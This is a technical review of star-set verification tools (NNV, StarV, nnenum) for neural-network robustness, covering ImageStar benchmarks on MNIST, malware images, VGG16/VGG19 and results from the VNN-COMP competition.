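*NNV 2.0* includes a harder test, the oval21 benchmark from the verification community's shared competition, which has 30 robustness questions on CIFAR-10 networks. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran NNV's over-approximate method on all 30, averaging 136.5 seconds. They list 11 results as "UNSAT" and none as "SAT".

NNV's UNSAT results on 11 of the 30 cases probably do not mean that it proved the property in those cases. UNSAT usually does mean that the property holds, because a verifier usually searches for a counterexample and UNSAT means that none exists.

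The evidence comes from RL, a benchmark of fully connected networks in the same table. For 50 RL questions, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues list 32 SAT and 14 UNSAT results for NNV, and 20 SAT and 11 UNSAT for MATLAB's commercial toolbox. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) later extended this comparison and reports, for 50 RL questions, 32 properties verified and 14 violated with NNV's over-approximate method, and 20 verified and 11 violated with the commercial toolbox.

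All four numbers match, but only if "SAT" in the 2023 table means that the property is satisfied. The oval21 results use the same headings, so the 11 listed as UNSAT are more likely to be violations than proofs. This is easy to miss because UNSAT means "proved" in the same paper's ACAS Xu results.

The 2026 rerun of oval21 fits this explanation. With the same over-approximate method, Tumlin and colleagues proved none of the 30 properties. They found 10 violations, left 14 properties undecided and reached the 900-second limit on the other six. The commercial tool also proved none and found nine violations. The reported average of 33.47 seconds for NNV must leave out the timeouts, since six runs of 900 seconds would bring the average to at least 180 seconds.

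A swapped pair of headings is easier to believe than NNV proving 11 properties in 2023 and none in 2026, with a newer version on newer hardware. The second explanation remains possible, so it is worth rerunning the 2023 code before citing the 11 proofs.

### A test that both tools pass

NNV3 also includes a comparison on MNIST-ResNet-8, a residual network for handwritten digits. Tumlin and colleagues let every pixel of 25 test images vary by up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 grey levels out of 255. NNV ran in a relaxed mode that skips half of the LPs, and the commercial tool used its implementation of DeepPoly. Both verified all 25 images at every perturbation size, so the test does not show which method is more precise.

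NNV and the commercial tool differ only in running time. NNV took 6.13 seconds at the smallest perturbation and 34.94 at the largest, while the commercial tool stayed between 10.28 and 10.41. NNV was faster for perturbations of 1 and 2 grey levels and slower for 4 and 8.

The result shows that NNV 3 can certify at least one network with residual connections, although its published list of layers still contains no addition layer.

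### Malware images

Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, used ImageStars on images made from program files. Each byte of a file becomes one grey pixel, and programs from the same malware family tend to share visible patterns. The Malimg data set contains 9,339 such images from 25 families.

Robinette and colleagues resized the images to 64 × 64 pixels and trained three small networks to classify them by family. One has no hidden layer, and the other two each have a single convolutional layer, listed with size 4 or 16. They tested five images from each family, 125 in all, and let every pixel vary by up to 1, 2 or 3 of 255 grey levels.

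NNV first ran the network on 500 random images from each input set to look for a failure. If it found none, it tried a relaxed analysis that skips half of the LPs, and then the ordinary over-approximate analysis if the relaxed one failed. Robinette and colleagues also ran nnenum on the same questions. The times are averages per image:

| Hidden layer | Perturbation | NNV: proved | nnenum: proved | NNV: seconds | nnenum: seconds |
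|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/255 | 85% | 90% | 0.84 | 3.60 |
| None | 3/255 | 79% | 82% | 0.85 | 3.69 |
| Size 4 | 1/255 | 89% | 94% | 17.75 | 11.59 |
| Size 4 | 3/255 | 62% | 66% | 82.18 | 11.13 |
| Size 16 | 1/255 | 88% | 90% | 85.00 | 38.66 |
| Size 16 | 3/255 | 67% | 64% | 710.25 | 43.43 |

The first two rows are a check on the comparison, because a network with no hidden layer is affine and both tools can compute its outputs exactly. The tools should therefore prove the same images, but their results differ by three to five percentage points. One possible cause is that NNV compared the scores' separate ranges instead of their differences. The tools also received their input sets in different forms.

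Whatever the cause of this gap, the gaps on the two convolutional networks are no larger, so they are not good evidence that either method is more precise. The differences in running time are clearer. NNV was faster on the affine network, but on the largest network at 3/255 it took almost 12 minutes per image, about 16 times as long as nnenum.

The results also differ widely between families. At 2/255, NNV proved all five images on all three networks for 14 of the 25 families, but for Autorun.K and Swizzor.gen!I it proved none on any network. A shortage of training images does not explain this, because NNV proved every image of Skintrim.N, the family with the fewest. The overall figure of 83% is therefore a poor guide for a user whose threat is Autorun.K.

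Robinette and colleagues stress that perturbations should be meaningful in the domain. They illustrate this with a second data set, which describes programs by 2,381 measured features rather than images. For the simplest network, NNV proved 19 of 100 samples robust when every feature could vary by 0.1% of its range, and 96 when only the continuous and discrete features could vary by that amount. NNV and nnenum gave the same counts on that network, so the choice of perturbation mattered far more there than the choice of tool.

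The Malimg test has the same weakness. It models an attack as a small independent change to every pixel, but an attacker who edits a malicious program has to keep it working and can change some bytes a lot while leaving others alone.

### Video and perturbed weights

*Robustness Verification of Video Classification Neural Networks* (2025) extended ImageStars to video by adding a fourth dimension, for the frames, to the anchor and generators. NNV 3 calls these sets VolumeStars. One generator can describe a change across a whole clip, and the affine argument for convolution still holds for filters that slide through both time and space.

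Tumlin and colleagues tested a classifier for four-frame clips made from MNIST digits. Every pixel in every frame could vary by up to 1, 2 or 3 of 255 grey levels. At each of these limits, NNV proved 7 of 10 clips robust, in 35 to 38 seconds on average, and left the other three undecided. If the ten clips were a random sample, the share of all clips that NNV could prove robust could plausibly lie between 35% and 93%.

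The identical counts and nearly identical times suggest that the method easily handles perturbations of this size on such a small network. Longer clips are harder because each extra frame adds pixels to every generator and generators to the set. Tumlin and colleagues describe their experiments as demonstrations of feasibility rather than studies of scalability, and the video result supports only feasibility.

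*ModelStar* (2026) extends the ImageStar framework to networks whose weights vary, for example because they are stored with fewer bits. Tumlin and colleagues tested it on a fully connected MNIST network with five hidden layers, changing one layer at a time. When each weight in one of the later layers could shift by up to 0.2% of that layer's weight range, the rounding error of 8-bit storage, ModelStar verified 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method, Certificated-Robust.

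The earlier method can handle only a uniform bound across each row of weights, so Tumlin and colleagues gave all the weights the same bound to keep the test fair. They count the remaining images as unknown. The comparison is controlled because both methods use the same network, images and bound, but it involves no convolution and does not show how ModelStar would perform on an image classifier with wide convolutional layers.

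### Medical images

Published figures for ImageStars on medical images are scarce. VeriVITAL's *Medical Imaging*, a page of NNV's documentation, contains example code for three-dimensional scans. The code lets every point of the scan vary by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, builds a VolumeStar and runs the over-approximate analysis. The page does not report what share of scans were verified.

For larger medical networks, NNV 3 uses a probabilistic mode, which runs the network on sampled inputs and estimates a set that should contain nearly all outputs. Tumlin and colleagues describe using it on lung X-rays with networks that label every pixel. In their test on an object detector, the guarantee is that, with at least 99.9% confidence over the calibration sample, a new input from the same distribution has at least a 99.9% probability of giving an output inside the set.

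This kind of result is weaker than an ImageStar proof, even when both come from the same tool. The estimated set may leave out some outputs, so a few of the inputs being checked could still cause a failure.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) tests common models under natural corruptions on MedMNIST v2, a collection of small biomedical images. It concludes that the probability of a correct label is a more practical measure than worst-case robustness when the perturbations are realistic.

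This argument is reasonable for scanner noise or a slightly blurred image, because nobody chooses that noise to fool the network. It fits the MNIST tests above badly, since no scanner or camera darkens exactly the 25 brightest pixels of an image. It also fails against a deliberate attacker, because an attacker does not draw images at random and a failure rate of one in a thousand leaves many images to find.

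## Tests on ImageNet-size classifiers: VGG16 and VGG19

The classifiers in the previous section take images of at most a few thousand values. VGG16 and VGG19, which Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman published in 2014, sort 224 × 224 colour photographs (150,528 values each) into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. VGG16 has 13 convolutional, three fully connected and five max pooling layers, with about 138 million trained weights. It applies ReLU to about 13.6 million values per photograph. VGG19 has three more convolutional layers and applies ReLU to about 14.9 million values.

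### Twenty bell peppers

In 2020 Tran and colleagues ran the DeepFool attack on each of 20 photographs of bell peppers, using the attack library Foolbox. They then tested the segments original + (l + α) · diff described earlier, where l is the fraction of the attack already applied and δmax is the length of the segment. DeepFool's adversarial image usually lies just past the point where the network stops classifying the image as a bell pepper. The tests used l = 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98, which are close to that point.

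ImageStar proved the same share of images robust for δmax = 10⁻⁷ and δmax = 2 × 10⁻⁷. The times below are in seconds, with the shorter segment first.

| Network | l | Proved by ImageStar | ImageStar: seconds | DeepPoly version: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.96 | 85% | 318.60 / 319.93 | 319.04 / 327.61 |
| VGG16 | 0.97 | 85% | 323.41 / 324.90 | 324.93 / 317.27 |
| VGG16 | 0.98 | 85% | 315.26 / 332.92 | 315.54 / 468.59 |
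| VGG19 | 0.96 | 100% | 314.14 / 339.30 | 320.91 / 885.07 |
| VGG19 | 0.97 | 100% | 315.27 / 314.58 | 315.84 / 319.67 |
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 95% | 320.44 / 317.95 | 320.53 / 325.92 |

Tran and colleagues' DeepPoly version proved the same share as ImageStar in at least 11 of the 12 settings. The possible exception is VGG19 at l = 0.98 and δmax = 10⁻⁷, where the DeepPoly version is listed at 85% and ImageStar at 95%. The 85% is probably an error, because the DeepPoly version proved 95% on the longer segment, which contains the shorter one. These tests therefore don't show that either method is more precise. ImageStar was clearly faster in only two settings.

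Tran and colleagues don't say whether the times are totals. The same program took about 60 seconds on a single image, so 20 images would take 1,200 seconds one after another, or 300 seconds spread over the processor's four cores. The reported times fit a total for all 20 images.

For VGG16, three of the 20 photographs remained unproved at every level. An over-approximation can add little error on such a short segment, so VGG16 probably mislabels those three photographs outright. Running the network once on each would show whether it does, but Tran and colleagues do not report doing so.

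### A ten-millionth of the way

At δmax = 10⁻⁷, each segment covers one ten-millionth of the distance from the original photograph to the adversarial one. Covering the whole distance with the longer segments would take five million proofs, which at a minute each is nine and a half years of computing for one photograph and one attack.

Exact analysis could finish mainly because the segments are short. Suppose each of VGG19's 14.9 million ReLU inputs changed sign exactly once on the path to the adversarial image, at evenly spread points. A segment covering one ten-millionth of the path would contain about 1.5 of those changes. Most ReLU inputs probably keep their sign along the whole path, so a typical segment should contain fewer, plus a few points where a different input becomes the largest in a max pooling window. The exact method therefore has almost nothing to split on most of these segments.

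With only one variable, the number of pieces also grows slowly within each layer (at most 201 for 200 undecided windows with two candidates each), and each piece needs only an anchor and one generator, which together take about 51 MB at the largest layers of the network.

### Exact against over-approximate analysis

Tran and colleagues compared exact and over-approximate analysis on one bell pepper photograph at six levels of attack. On VGG16, both methods proved all 12 segments robust. The exact method took 64 to 68 seconds and the over-approximate method took 59 to 61.

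VGG19 gave more varied results:

| l | δmax | Exact: result | Exact: seconds | Over-approximate: result | Over-approximate: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10⁻⁷ | robust | 234.1 | robust | 72.1 |
| 50% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | robust | 1,769.7 | robust | 196.9 |
| 80% | 10⁻⁷ | robust | 67.1 | robust | 63.3 |
| 80% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | robust | 174.6 | robust | 200.9 |
| 95% | 10⁻⁷ | robust | 73.1 | robust | 67.6 |
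| 95% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | robust | 146.2 | robust | 121.9 |
| 97% | 10⁻⁷ | robust | 77.3 | robust | 64.4 |
| 97% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | robust | 121.7 | robust | 107.2 |
| 98% | 10⁻⁷ | not robust | 67.7 | unknown | 64.5 |
| 98% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | not robust | 205.0 | unknown | 107.4 |
| 98.999% | 10⁻⁷ | not robust | 71.9 | unknown | 68.3 |
| 98.999% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | not robust | 106.8 | unknown | 101.0 |

On the longer segment at 50%, the exact method took 1,770 seconds and the over-approximate method took 197. Doubling the segment's length multiplied the exact method's time by 7.6 at 50% but by only 1.6 at 97%. The exact method's running time therefore depends heavily on where the segment lies, and a user could not have predicted from the photograph or the attack level that the segment at 50% would be the slow one.

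At 80%, the exact method was the faster of the two methods on the longer segment, probably because it made few splits and carried no added variables through the later layers.

Solver tolerance may cause some of the splitting. By default, LP solvers typically allow constraint violations of around 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷, and here the whole range of α is 10⁻⁷. A solver could accept an α just outside the segment and so treat an empty piece as if it contained images, and the program would then carry that piece through the remaining layers. Writing the same set with the generator δmax · diff and a variable between 0 and 1 avoids the problem. Tran and colleagues describe the set with the small range but don't say whether NNV rescales it.

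### The failures at 98%

In the last four rows, only the exact method gave a conclusive result. It returned counterexamples, including an image of a pepper that VGG19 labels as a strawberry.

An ordinary test would probably have found these failures too. VGG19 labels the photograph correctly at 97% of the attack and mislabels it at 98%, so the label changes somewhere in between. A failing segment contains both correctly and wrongly labelled images only if the label changes within that segment, which covers one ten-millionth of the path. VGG19 therefore most likely mislabels every image in all four segments. If so, running it once on any of those images would give a counterexample in far less than a minute.

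The result also fits the test on 20 photographs, in which ImageStar proved all 20 for VGG19 at l = 0.97 and 19 at l = 0.98. If this photograph is one of the 20, it is probably the one ImageStar failed to prove at l = 0.98. In that case the over-approximate method proved everything on VGG19 that could be proved.

### Time per layer type

Tran and colleagues also timed each type of layer in VGG19, for the shorter segment at 50%. The five max pooling layers and 18 ReLU layers took nearly all the time, and the convolutional and fully connected layers took very little. Tran and colleagues attribute this to the LPs that find pixel ranges and test max-point candidates, and say the way to speed up the method is to solve fewer LPs.

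The quick ranges already remove most of these LPs. Most of the VGG runs took little more than a minute, in which four cores can solve about 24,000 LPs if each takes 0.01 seconds. VGG19 has 14.9 million ReLU inputs, so at that speed the quick ranges must have settled the sign of at least 99.8% of them without an LP. This is easy for short segments, because most pixels barely change and stay well away from zero.

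A wider input set leaves more pixels undecided, so the analysis must solve more LPs, each with more variables. It also causes a memory problem that solving the LPs faster would not fix.

### The memory limit

Generator images take up most of the memory. Tran and colleagues give the example of 100 undecided pixels in the first ReLU layer of VGG19. Each adds a generator, so the next layer receives a set with at least 100 generators of size 224 × 224 × 64. Each generator has 3,211,264 entries and takes 25.7 million bytes in double precision (8 bytes per entry), so 100 generators take 2.57 billion bytes. This matches the 2.4 GB they report, if a gigabyte is 2³⁰ bytes.

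The test computer had 62.8 GB of memory, which could hold only about 2,600 generators of the size they reach after the first convolutional layer. An attack that may change every value of a photograph starts with 150,528 generators. After that layer they would take 3.9 terabytes, even before the analysis reached any undecided pixels.

Over-approximation therefore does not solve the problem of large input sets. It usually saves time, but it can need more memory than exact analysis when only a few pixels are undecided, because an exact split adds no generators. Tran and colleagues say that computing time, memory use and the looseness of the result all increase sharply as the input set grows, and they expect zonotope and DeepPoly-style methods to have the same problems.

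### How SparseImageStar saves memory

Nearly all of those bytes are zeros when each generator starts from a single pixel. VGG16's first two convolutional layers each have 64 filters of size 3 × 3. After the first layer, a one-pixel generator has at most 576 nonzero entries. After the second, the disturbance has spread to at most 25 pixels per channel, so at most 1,600 of the generator's 3.2 million entries are nonzero. The SparseImageStar of Tran and colleagues stores only the nonzero entries.

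StarV first flattens every image into a column of a matrix. According to VeriVITAL's *ImageStar & VolumeStar*, the ImageStar keeps its images in their original shape because a convolution on flattened images would become a multiplication by a dense matrix. For the first layer of VGG16, that matrix has 3.2 million rows and 150,528 columns, or 480 billion entries. But each output value depends on only 27 input values, a 3 × 3 block in three colour channels, so a sparse format needs to store at most 27 nonzero entries per row.

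StarV supports two sparse matrix formats. Coordinate format (COO) records the row, column and value of each nonzero entry. Compressed sparse row format (CSR) lists the entries row by row, so it can replace the row numbers with one index per row that marks where the row begins. CSR takes less memory than COO when rows hold several entries each, but more when most rows are empty.

Flattening an image into a column does not preserve which pixels are neighbours. In a 4 × 4 image read row by row, pixel (1, 2) is at position 2 and pixel (2, 2), directly below it, is at position 6. Positions 4 and 5 are adjacent in the column but at opposite edges of the image. StarV corrects for this by shifting the stored positions.

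A small example shows why this is possible. Suppose only pixel (2, 2) of the 4 × 4 image varies, so the flattened generator has a single 1, at position 6. With a stride of 1, the earlier filter, with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 0), gives a 3 × 3 output. Each filter weight multiplies the varying pixel in exactly one window. Subtracting the weight's offset within the filter from the pixel's row and column gives that window's position in the output.

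| Filter weight | Window in which it meets pixel (2, 2) starts at | Position in the flattened output | Value stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| top left, 1 | (2, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| top right, 1 | (2, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| bottom left, −1 | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| bottom right, 0 | (1, 1) | 1 | nothing |

The program turns one stored entry into three and skips the 15 zeros. When two nonzero pixels of a generator contribute to the same output position, the program adds their contributions. It drops any shifts that lead outside the image.

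StarV computes the whole convolution as a product of two sparse matrices, one for the filters and one for the generators, so it can process a complete feature map (one channel of a layer's output) in one operation. It handles average pooling the same way, since average pooling is a convolution with equal weights.

Sparse storage saves less memory in the later layers, because each convolution spreads a generator over more pixels. By the last convolutional layers of VGG16, one pixel of the photograph can affect most of the image. Once most entries are nonzero, a sparse format takes more space than a plain array because it must also store their positions. However, an image in these layers has only 14 × 14 × 512 entries, 32 times fewer than in the first layers. ReLU also makes the generators sparser, because a pixel that is never positive becomes zero in all of them.

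### VGG16 with up to 3,000 varying pixels

Tran and colleagues tested StarV on a photograph of corn, using the VGG16 network from the shared verification competition of 2023. They picked between 200 and 3,000 pixels at random and let each vary by 0.001/255, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. The time limit was 12 hours. Both sparse formats proved all four sets robust:

| Varying pixels | Variables in the output set | StarV, CSR: seconds | StarV, COO: seconds | nnenum: seconds | β-CROWN: seconds |
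|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 358 | 642.5 | 871.2 | 744.0 | 26,782.3 |
| 400 | 642 | 1,089.4 | 1,543.2 | 1,354.8 | timeout |
| 1,000 | 1,613 | 2,512.1 | 4,076.5 | timeout | timeout |
| 3,000 | 4,871 | 7,708.7 | 17,362.4 | out of memory | timeout |

Plain ImageStars ran out of memory on every set in both StarV and NNV, and rewriting the max pooling layers as ReLU layers did not help. DeepPoly also ran out of memory each time, while Marabou and α,β-CROWN reached the time limit. At 200 and 400 pixels, nnenum took 16% and 24% longer than StarV.

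The second column shows how few neurons the analysis had to relax. At 200 pixels it ended with 358 variables, 200 for the varying pixels and 158 for undecided ReLU inputs and pooling windows. On the larger sets it added 242, 613 and 1,871. (A "pixel" here must mean a single colour value at a single position. If all three colours of 200 positions varied, the set would start with 600 variables.)

Even when 3,000 pixels varied, only about 0.01% of VGG16's more than 15 million ReLU inputs and pooling windows were undecided. VGG16 is therefore almost an affine function on these sets, and the analysis relies almost entirely on the exact treatment of affine layers. This is why a method that solves LPs can finish on such a large network, but the test gives little evidence of how well the max pooling relaxation performs.

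StarV's time grew roughly in proportion to the number of varying pixels, at 2.5 to 3.2 seconds each in CSR format. At that rate, a proof with all 150,528 values varying would take about four and a half days, but the rate probably would not hold, because each additional undecided neuron makes every later LP larger.

The comparison with nnenum may already be out of date. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), nnenum's developers report that the 2026 version uses less memory for sparse operations such as convolution. In the comparison, nnenum failed at 3,000 pixels because of memory and at 1,000 pixels because it ran out of time.

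### The 18-fold saving

Tran and colleagues state that sparse storage is 18 times more memory-efficient than plain ImageStars, based on a smaller set for the same network, in which 20 pixels vary. The two sparse formats needed up to 38.91 MB and plain ImageStars up to 0.59 GB, a ratio of about 15 whether a gigabyte is 1,000 or 1,024 MB. A ratio of 18 would fit a sparse peak of about 33 MB, so the claim may refer to whichever sparse format used less memory.

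The saving should grow with the number of varying pixels. The dense total of 0.59 GB is about the size of 23 full arrays at the largest layers, which would be the anchor, the 20 original generators and two more for undecided pixels. Each array takes 25.7 MB. If StarV stores the anchor in full, the anchor accounts for two-thirds of the sparse total, and all the generators together take only about 13 MB. Each additional varying pixel adds 25.7 MB to the dense total and far less to the sparse total, so the saving at 3,000 pixels should be much larger than 18-fold.

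This arithmetic does not explain why plain ImageStars failed at 200 pixels. The test computer had 125.7 GB of memory. At the largest layers, the anchor and 200 generators take 5.2 GB, and even all 358 generators of the final set would take only 9.2 GB. The programs may have used up the rest of the memory on working copies during ReLU and pooling, or they may have exceeded the smaller memory of the graphics card. Tran and colleagues don't say which, so part of the advantage may come from a better program rather than the sparse format.

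### A thousandth of a grey level

A perturbation of 0.001/255 lets each chosen value move by a thousandth of one grey level. The MNIST, malware and video tests in the previous section used perturbations 1,000 to 8,000 times larger, from 1 to 8 grey levels.

An ordinary image file stores whole-number pixel values, so the original photograph is the only image in any of these four sets that such a file can store. The proofs cover changes made after a program reads the file, such as small differences in how it resizes the photograph to 224 × 224. They do not cover an attacker's edits to the file, sensor noise, or a change in lighting.

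The perturbation is still much larger in one respect than in the 2020 tests, where the input varied only along a segment towards one adversarial image. The 3,000-pixel set contains every combination of 3,000 independent changes, including the worst one, which an attack program might miss.

### Attacks that choose their own pixels

Tran and colleagues call these sets pixel attacks, but they chose the pixels before the analysis began. In a real few-pixel attack, the attacker chooses which pixels to change after looking at the photograph, and can usually set them to any colour. A proof for one random choice of 3,000 pixels does not cover changes to any other pixels.

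Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, explain why a separate range for each pixel can't describe an attacker who may change any t pixels. Any pixel could be one of the t, so every pixel needs its full range from black to white. The resulting set contains every possible image, and no useful classifier gives them all the same label.

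Checking each choice of pixels separately takes too long. A 28 × 28 digit has about 80 million choices of three pixels, and a 224 × 224 photograph has about 21 trillion. CoVerD, an exact verifier for this problem, instead finds a collection of larger sets, of up to 200 pixels each, so that every choice of t pixels lies inside at least one. It then checks these larger sets and breaks up any that fail. It may call the underlying verifier up to a million times for one image.

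A single ImageStar can fit the set of attacked images more closely than a box does. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen prove that the smallest convex set containing all the attacked images of a grey picture is the full box with one further limit. Each pixel's change is measured as a fraction of its distance to black or to white, depending on the direction, and these fractions may add up to at most t. An ImageStar can express this with two variables per pixel, one for brightening and one for darkening, each between 0 and 1, and one extra row in C that keeps the sum of all the variables at or below t. A 28 × 28 digit would need 1,568 variables.

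This set is still much larger than the set of images the attacker can produce. For t = 1, it contains the image in which all 784 pixels have moved 1/784 of the way to white, but the attacker can change only one pixel. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested bounds over exactly this set with a DeepPoly-style method and no LPs. For t = 1, they proved robustness for 94 of the 97 robust images on one fully connected MNIST network, but for none of the 94 on the largest convolutional MNIST network or the 61 on a CIFAR-10 network. ImageStars keep more of the relations between neurons and might do better, but Tran and colleagues did not test sets of this kind.

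The new bounds did help when CoVerD used them on its smaller pixel sets, making it 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest tests. Those tests used eight graphics processors and a limit of five hours per image, on classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and small pictures of clothing. Photographs with 50,176 pixel positions are far larger than any of these images.

Tran and colleagues wrote in 2020 that only one earlier method, from Ruan, Wu and colleagues in 2018, could handle networks as large as VGG. That method bounds how many pixels of an image can change without changing the label. An ImageStar proof instead covers changes whose directions and sizes are fixed in advance.

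### Residual networks and larger perturbations

Star-set tools have made progress on residual networks in 2026. NNV 3's proofs for a residual network allowed every pixel of an MNIST digit to change by up to 8 grey levels. That is 8,000 times the perturbation in the VGG16 test, but an MNIST image has only 1/192 as many values as a VGG16 input.

nnenum's developers added some support for residual connections this year. According to Ladner and colleagues, they entered the competition's VGG16 benchmark but neither of its two main residual image benchmarks, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The networks in those benchmarks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and take at most 9,408 input values, about a sixteenth of what VGG16 takes.

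The group behind NNV has also released n2v, a Python successor to the Matlab tool. It solves LPs in batches with the open-source solver HiGHS. LPs take up most of the running time on VGG networks, so this targets the main bottleneck, but it does not by itself reduce the memory that generator images take.

For perturbations too large for a sound proof, Tumlin and colleagues use NNV 3's probabilistic mode. They applied it to TinyYOLO, an object detector, with a perturbation of one grey level. They tested three of the benchmark's 72 questions, chosen at random, and the method returned "holds" on all three, in 111 to 132 seconds each. Each verdict required 9,230 sampled inputs to calibrate the estimated output set.

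This mode's running time depends mainly on how long the network takes to run, how many samples are needed to reach the user's required confidence, and how many outputs the network has. It does not depend on the number of undecided neurons, which limits ImageStars on VGG16.

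## Results from the shared verification competition

In nearly all the ImageStar tests so far, the developers of one tool compared it with others and chose the images and settings. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) removes part of that choice. Every year since 2020, its organisers have run verifiers on the same networks and questions, with each team configuring its own tool.

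### Rules and scoring

A competition instance consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances whose time limits should total at most six hours. The organisers run the tools on rented Amazon computers of equal cost, and each team picks the type that suits its program. One type has 64 virtual processors, 256 GB of memory and no graphics card. The others have fewer processors and a graphics card with 16 or 24 GB of memory.

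A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gets none for a timeout or "unknown". There is no bonus for finishing before the time limit. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and add up the benchmark scores.

Under the competition's scoring, a few wrong answers can cancel hundreds of correct ones. In 2026, nnenum gave 841 correct answers and 54 that counted as wrong on a benchmark of sentence classifiers. Penalties left it with 310 of the 8,410 points it had earned, for a benchmark score of 2.9.

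The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. A tool is therefore not penalised for a false proof if no other tool finds a counterexample.

Stanley Bak and Taylor Johnson, who co-wrote the 2020 ImageStar paper with two others, also help run the competition and write its reports. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) counted twelve teams in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, and both men also co-wrote the 2026 report with Ladner and colleagues. Bak's group enters nnenum and proposed the VGG16 benchmark, and Johnson's group enters NNV. Other organisers also enter tools, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed several of the image benchmarks.

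This overlap has not put the star-set tools on top. α,β-CROWN won in both 2023 and 2026:

| Tool | 2023 score (maximum 1,000) | 2023 place | 2026 score (maximum 2,400) | 2026 place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 930.9 | 1st of 7 | 2,344.0 | 1st of 13 |
| nnenum | 441.9 | 5th | 489.3 | 11th |
| NNV | 176.4 | 6th | 1,149.5 | 5th |

The 2026 figures are for the main track, which contains the benchmarks that at least half of the entrants voted for. Scores from different years don't measure quite the same thing, because the benchmarks change. The networks and properties grew larger and more complex every year between 2020 and 2022, according to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023).

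A tool scores nothing on a benchmark it doesn't enter. nnenum's 2023 score comes from only six of the ten benchmarks, and it solved every instance on two of those six.

### How much of nnenum is an ImageStar

nnenum's developers describe their tool in Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*. Its core is reachability analysis with star sets, and it uses the ImageStar method to push those sets through convolutions and other linear layers. Its results on convolutional networks are therefore evidence that the exact treatment of affine layers works in practice.

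nnenum's results are weaker evidence about the rest of the ImageStar method. The tool uses several levels of approximation, including zonotopes, and in 2023 its developers added bounds with one lower and one upper line per neuron, similar to DeepPoly and CROWN. If a fast approximation proves an instance, nnenum may never use a star with general constraints. The published totals don't show how often this happens. NNV's results bear more directly on ImageStars, although NNV also combines several methods.

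### VGG16 in 2023 and 2026

The VGG16 benchmark keeps the network's original max pooling layers. Its instances range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, and a random seed determines which pixels may vary. The table gives the number of instances each tool solved:

| Tool | 2023: proved | 2023: violations found | 2026: proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 15 | 0 | 18 |
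| Vibecheck | not entered | not entered | 16 |
| nnenum | 14 | 0 | no results |
| PyRAT | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| Marabou | 2 | 1 | not entered |
| NNV | not entered | not entered | no results |

In 2026 there were 18 instances with a total limit of six hours, so the average limit was 20 minutes. α,β-CROWN proved them all.

nnenum, NNV and n2v all name VGG16 among their 2026 benchmarks but don't appear in its results. Ladner and colleagues leave a tool out of a benchmark's results if it timed out on every instance, so the three probably solved none. For NNV this agrees with the 2025 test by Tran and colleagues, in which its plain ImageStars ran out of memory on VGG16 with only 200 varying pixels.

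nnenum's fall is harder to explain, because in 2023 it was just one instance behind the winner. It ran on the same type of computer in both years. A fault or slowdown in the 2026 version's new code for convolutions could have caused the failure. The instances may also have become harder for nnenum, since they were probably not the same. Three tools found a violation in 2023, while α,β-CROWN proved every instance in 2026. A change in the rules could also account for that difference, because earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints slightly.

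Whatever the cause, the star-set method itself did not get worse in three years. A competition result measures a particular program with particular settings, so wins and failures both call for caution in judging the method.

### Why StarV's test gave the opposite result

α,β-CROWN proved 15 VGG16 instances in the 2023 competition, within the six-hour total. In 2025, Tran and colleagues nevertheless presented StarV as the only tool that can verify VGG16 with up to 3,000 varying pixels on a local computer. In their test, α,β-CROWN finished none of the four VGG16 sets within 12 hours, and β-CROWN finished only the smallest.

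The number of pixels doesn't explain the disagreement. Tran and colleagues varied at most 3,000 values, while the competition's instances vary up to all 150,528. The size of each change might matter, but the benchmark's description doesn't give it. Tran and colleagues let each value move by only a thousandth of a grey level, so the competition's changes would have to be extremely small to make its instances easier.

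Main memory doesn't explain it either, since the α,β-CROWN team's competition machine had 128 GB and the StarV test machine had 125.7 GB. The graphics card could matter more, because α,β-CROWN gets much of its speed from computing bounds in parallel on one. It used a 24 GB card in the competition and could run far more slowly on a smaller card or on the processor alone.

A more likely cause is that Tran and colleagues ran the CROWN tools on the reluified network, which uses six ReLUs to compute each max-pooling window. VGG16 has about 1.53 million of these windows, so the rewriting adds about 9.2 million ReLUs to the original 13.6 million and ten ReLU layers to the original 15.

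The extra layers add a lot of computation for a method that substitutes bounds backwards. If the tool computes the input range of each ReLU layer by going back through all the earlier layers, 15 layers need 105 layer-to-layer steps and 25 layers need 300. According to its developers, α,β-CROWN supports max pooling directly, so it didn't need this rewriting.

Tripling the number of steps wouldn't turn 20 minutes into more than 12 hours, so the settings probably matter too. In the competition, the people who know a tool best choose its settings for each benchmark. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered a deliberately simple verifier called SuperSimple in 2026, partly because state-of-the-art verifiers are so hard to configure. An outsider who runs α,β-CROWN on an unusual network could easily get a much worse result than the tool's own team would.

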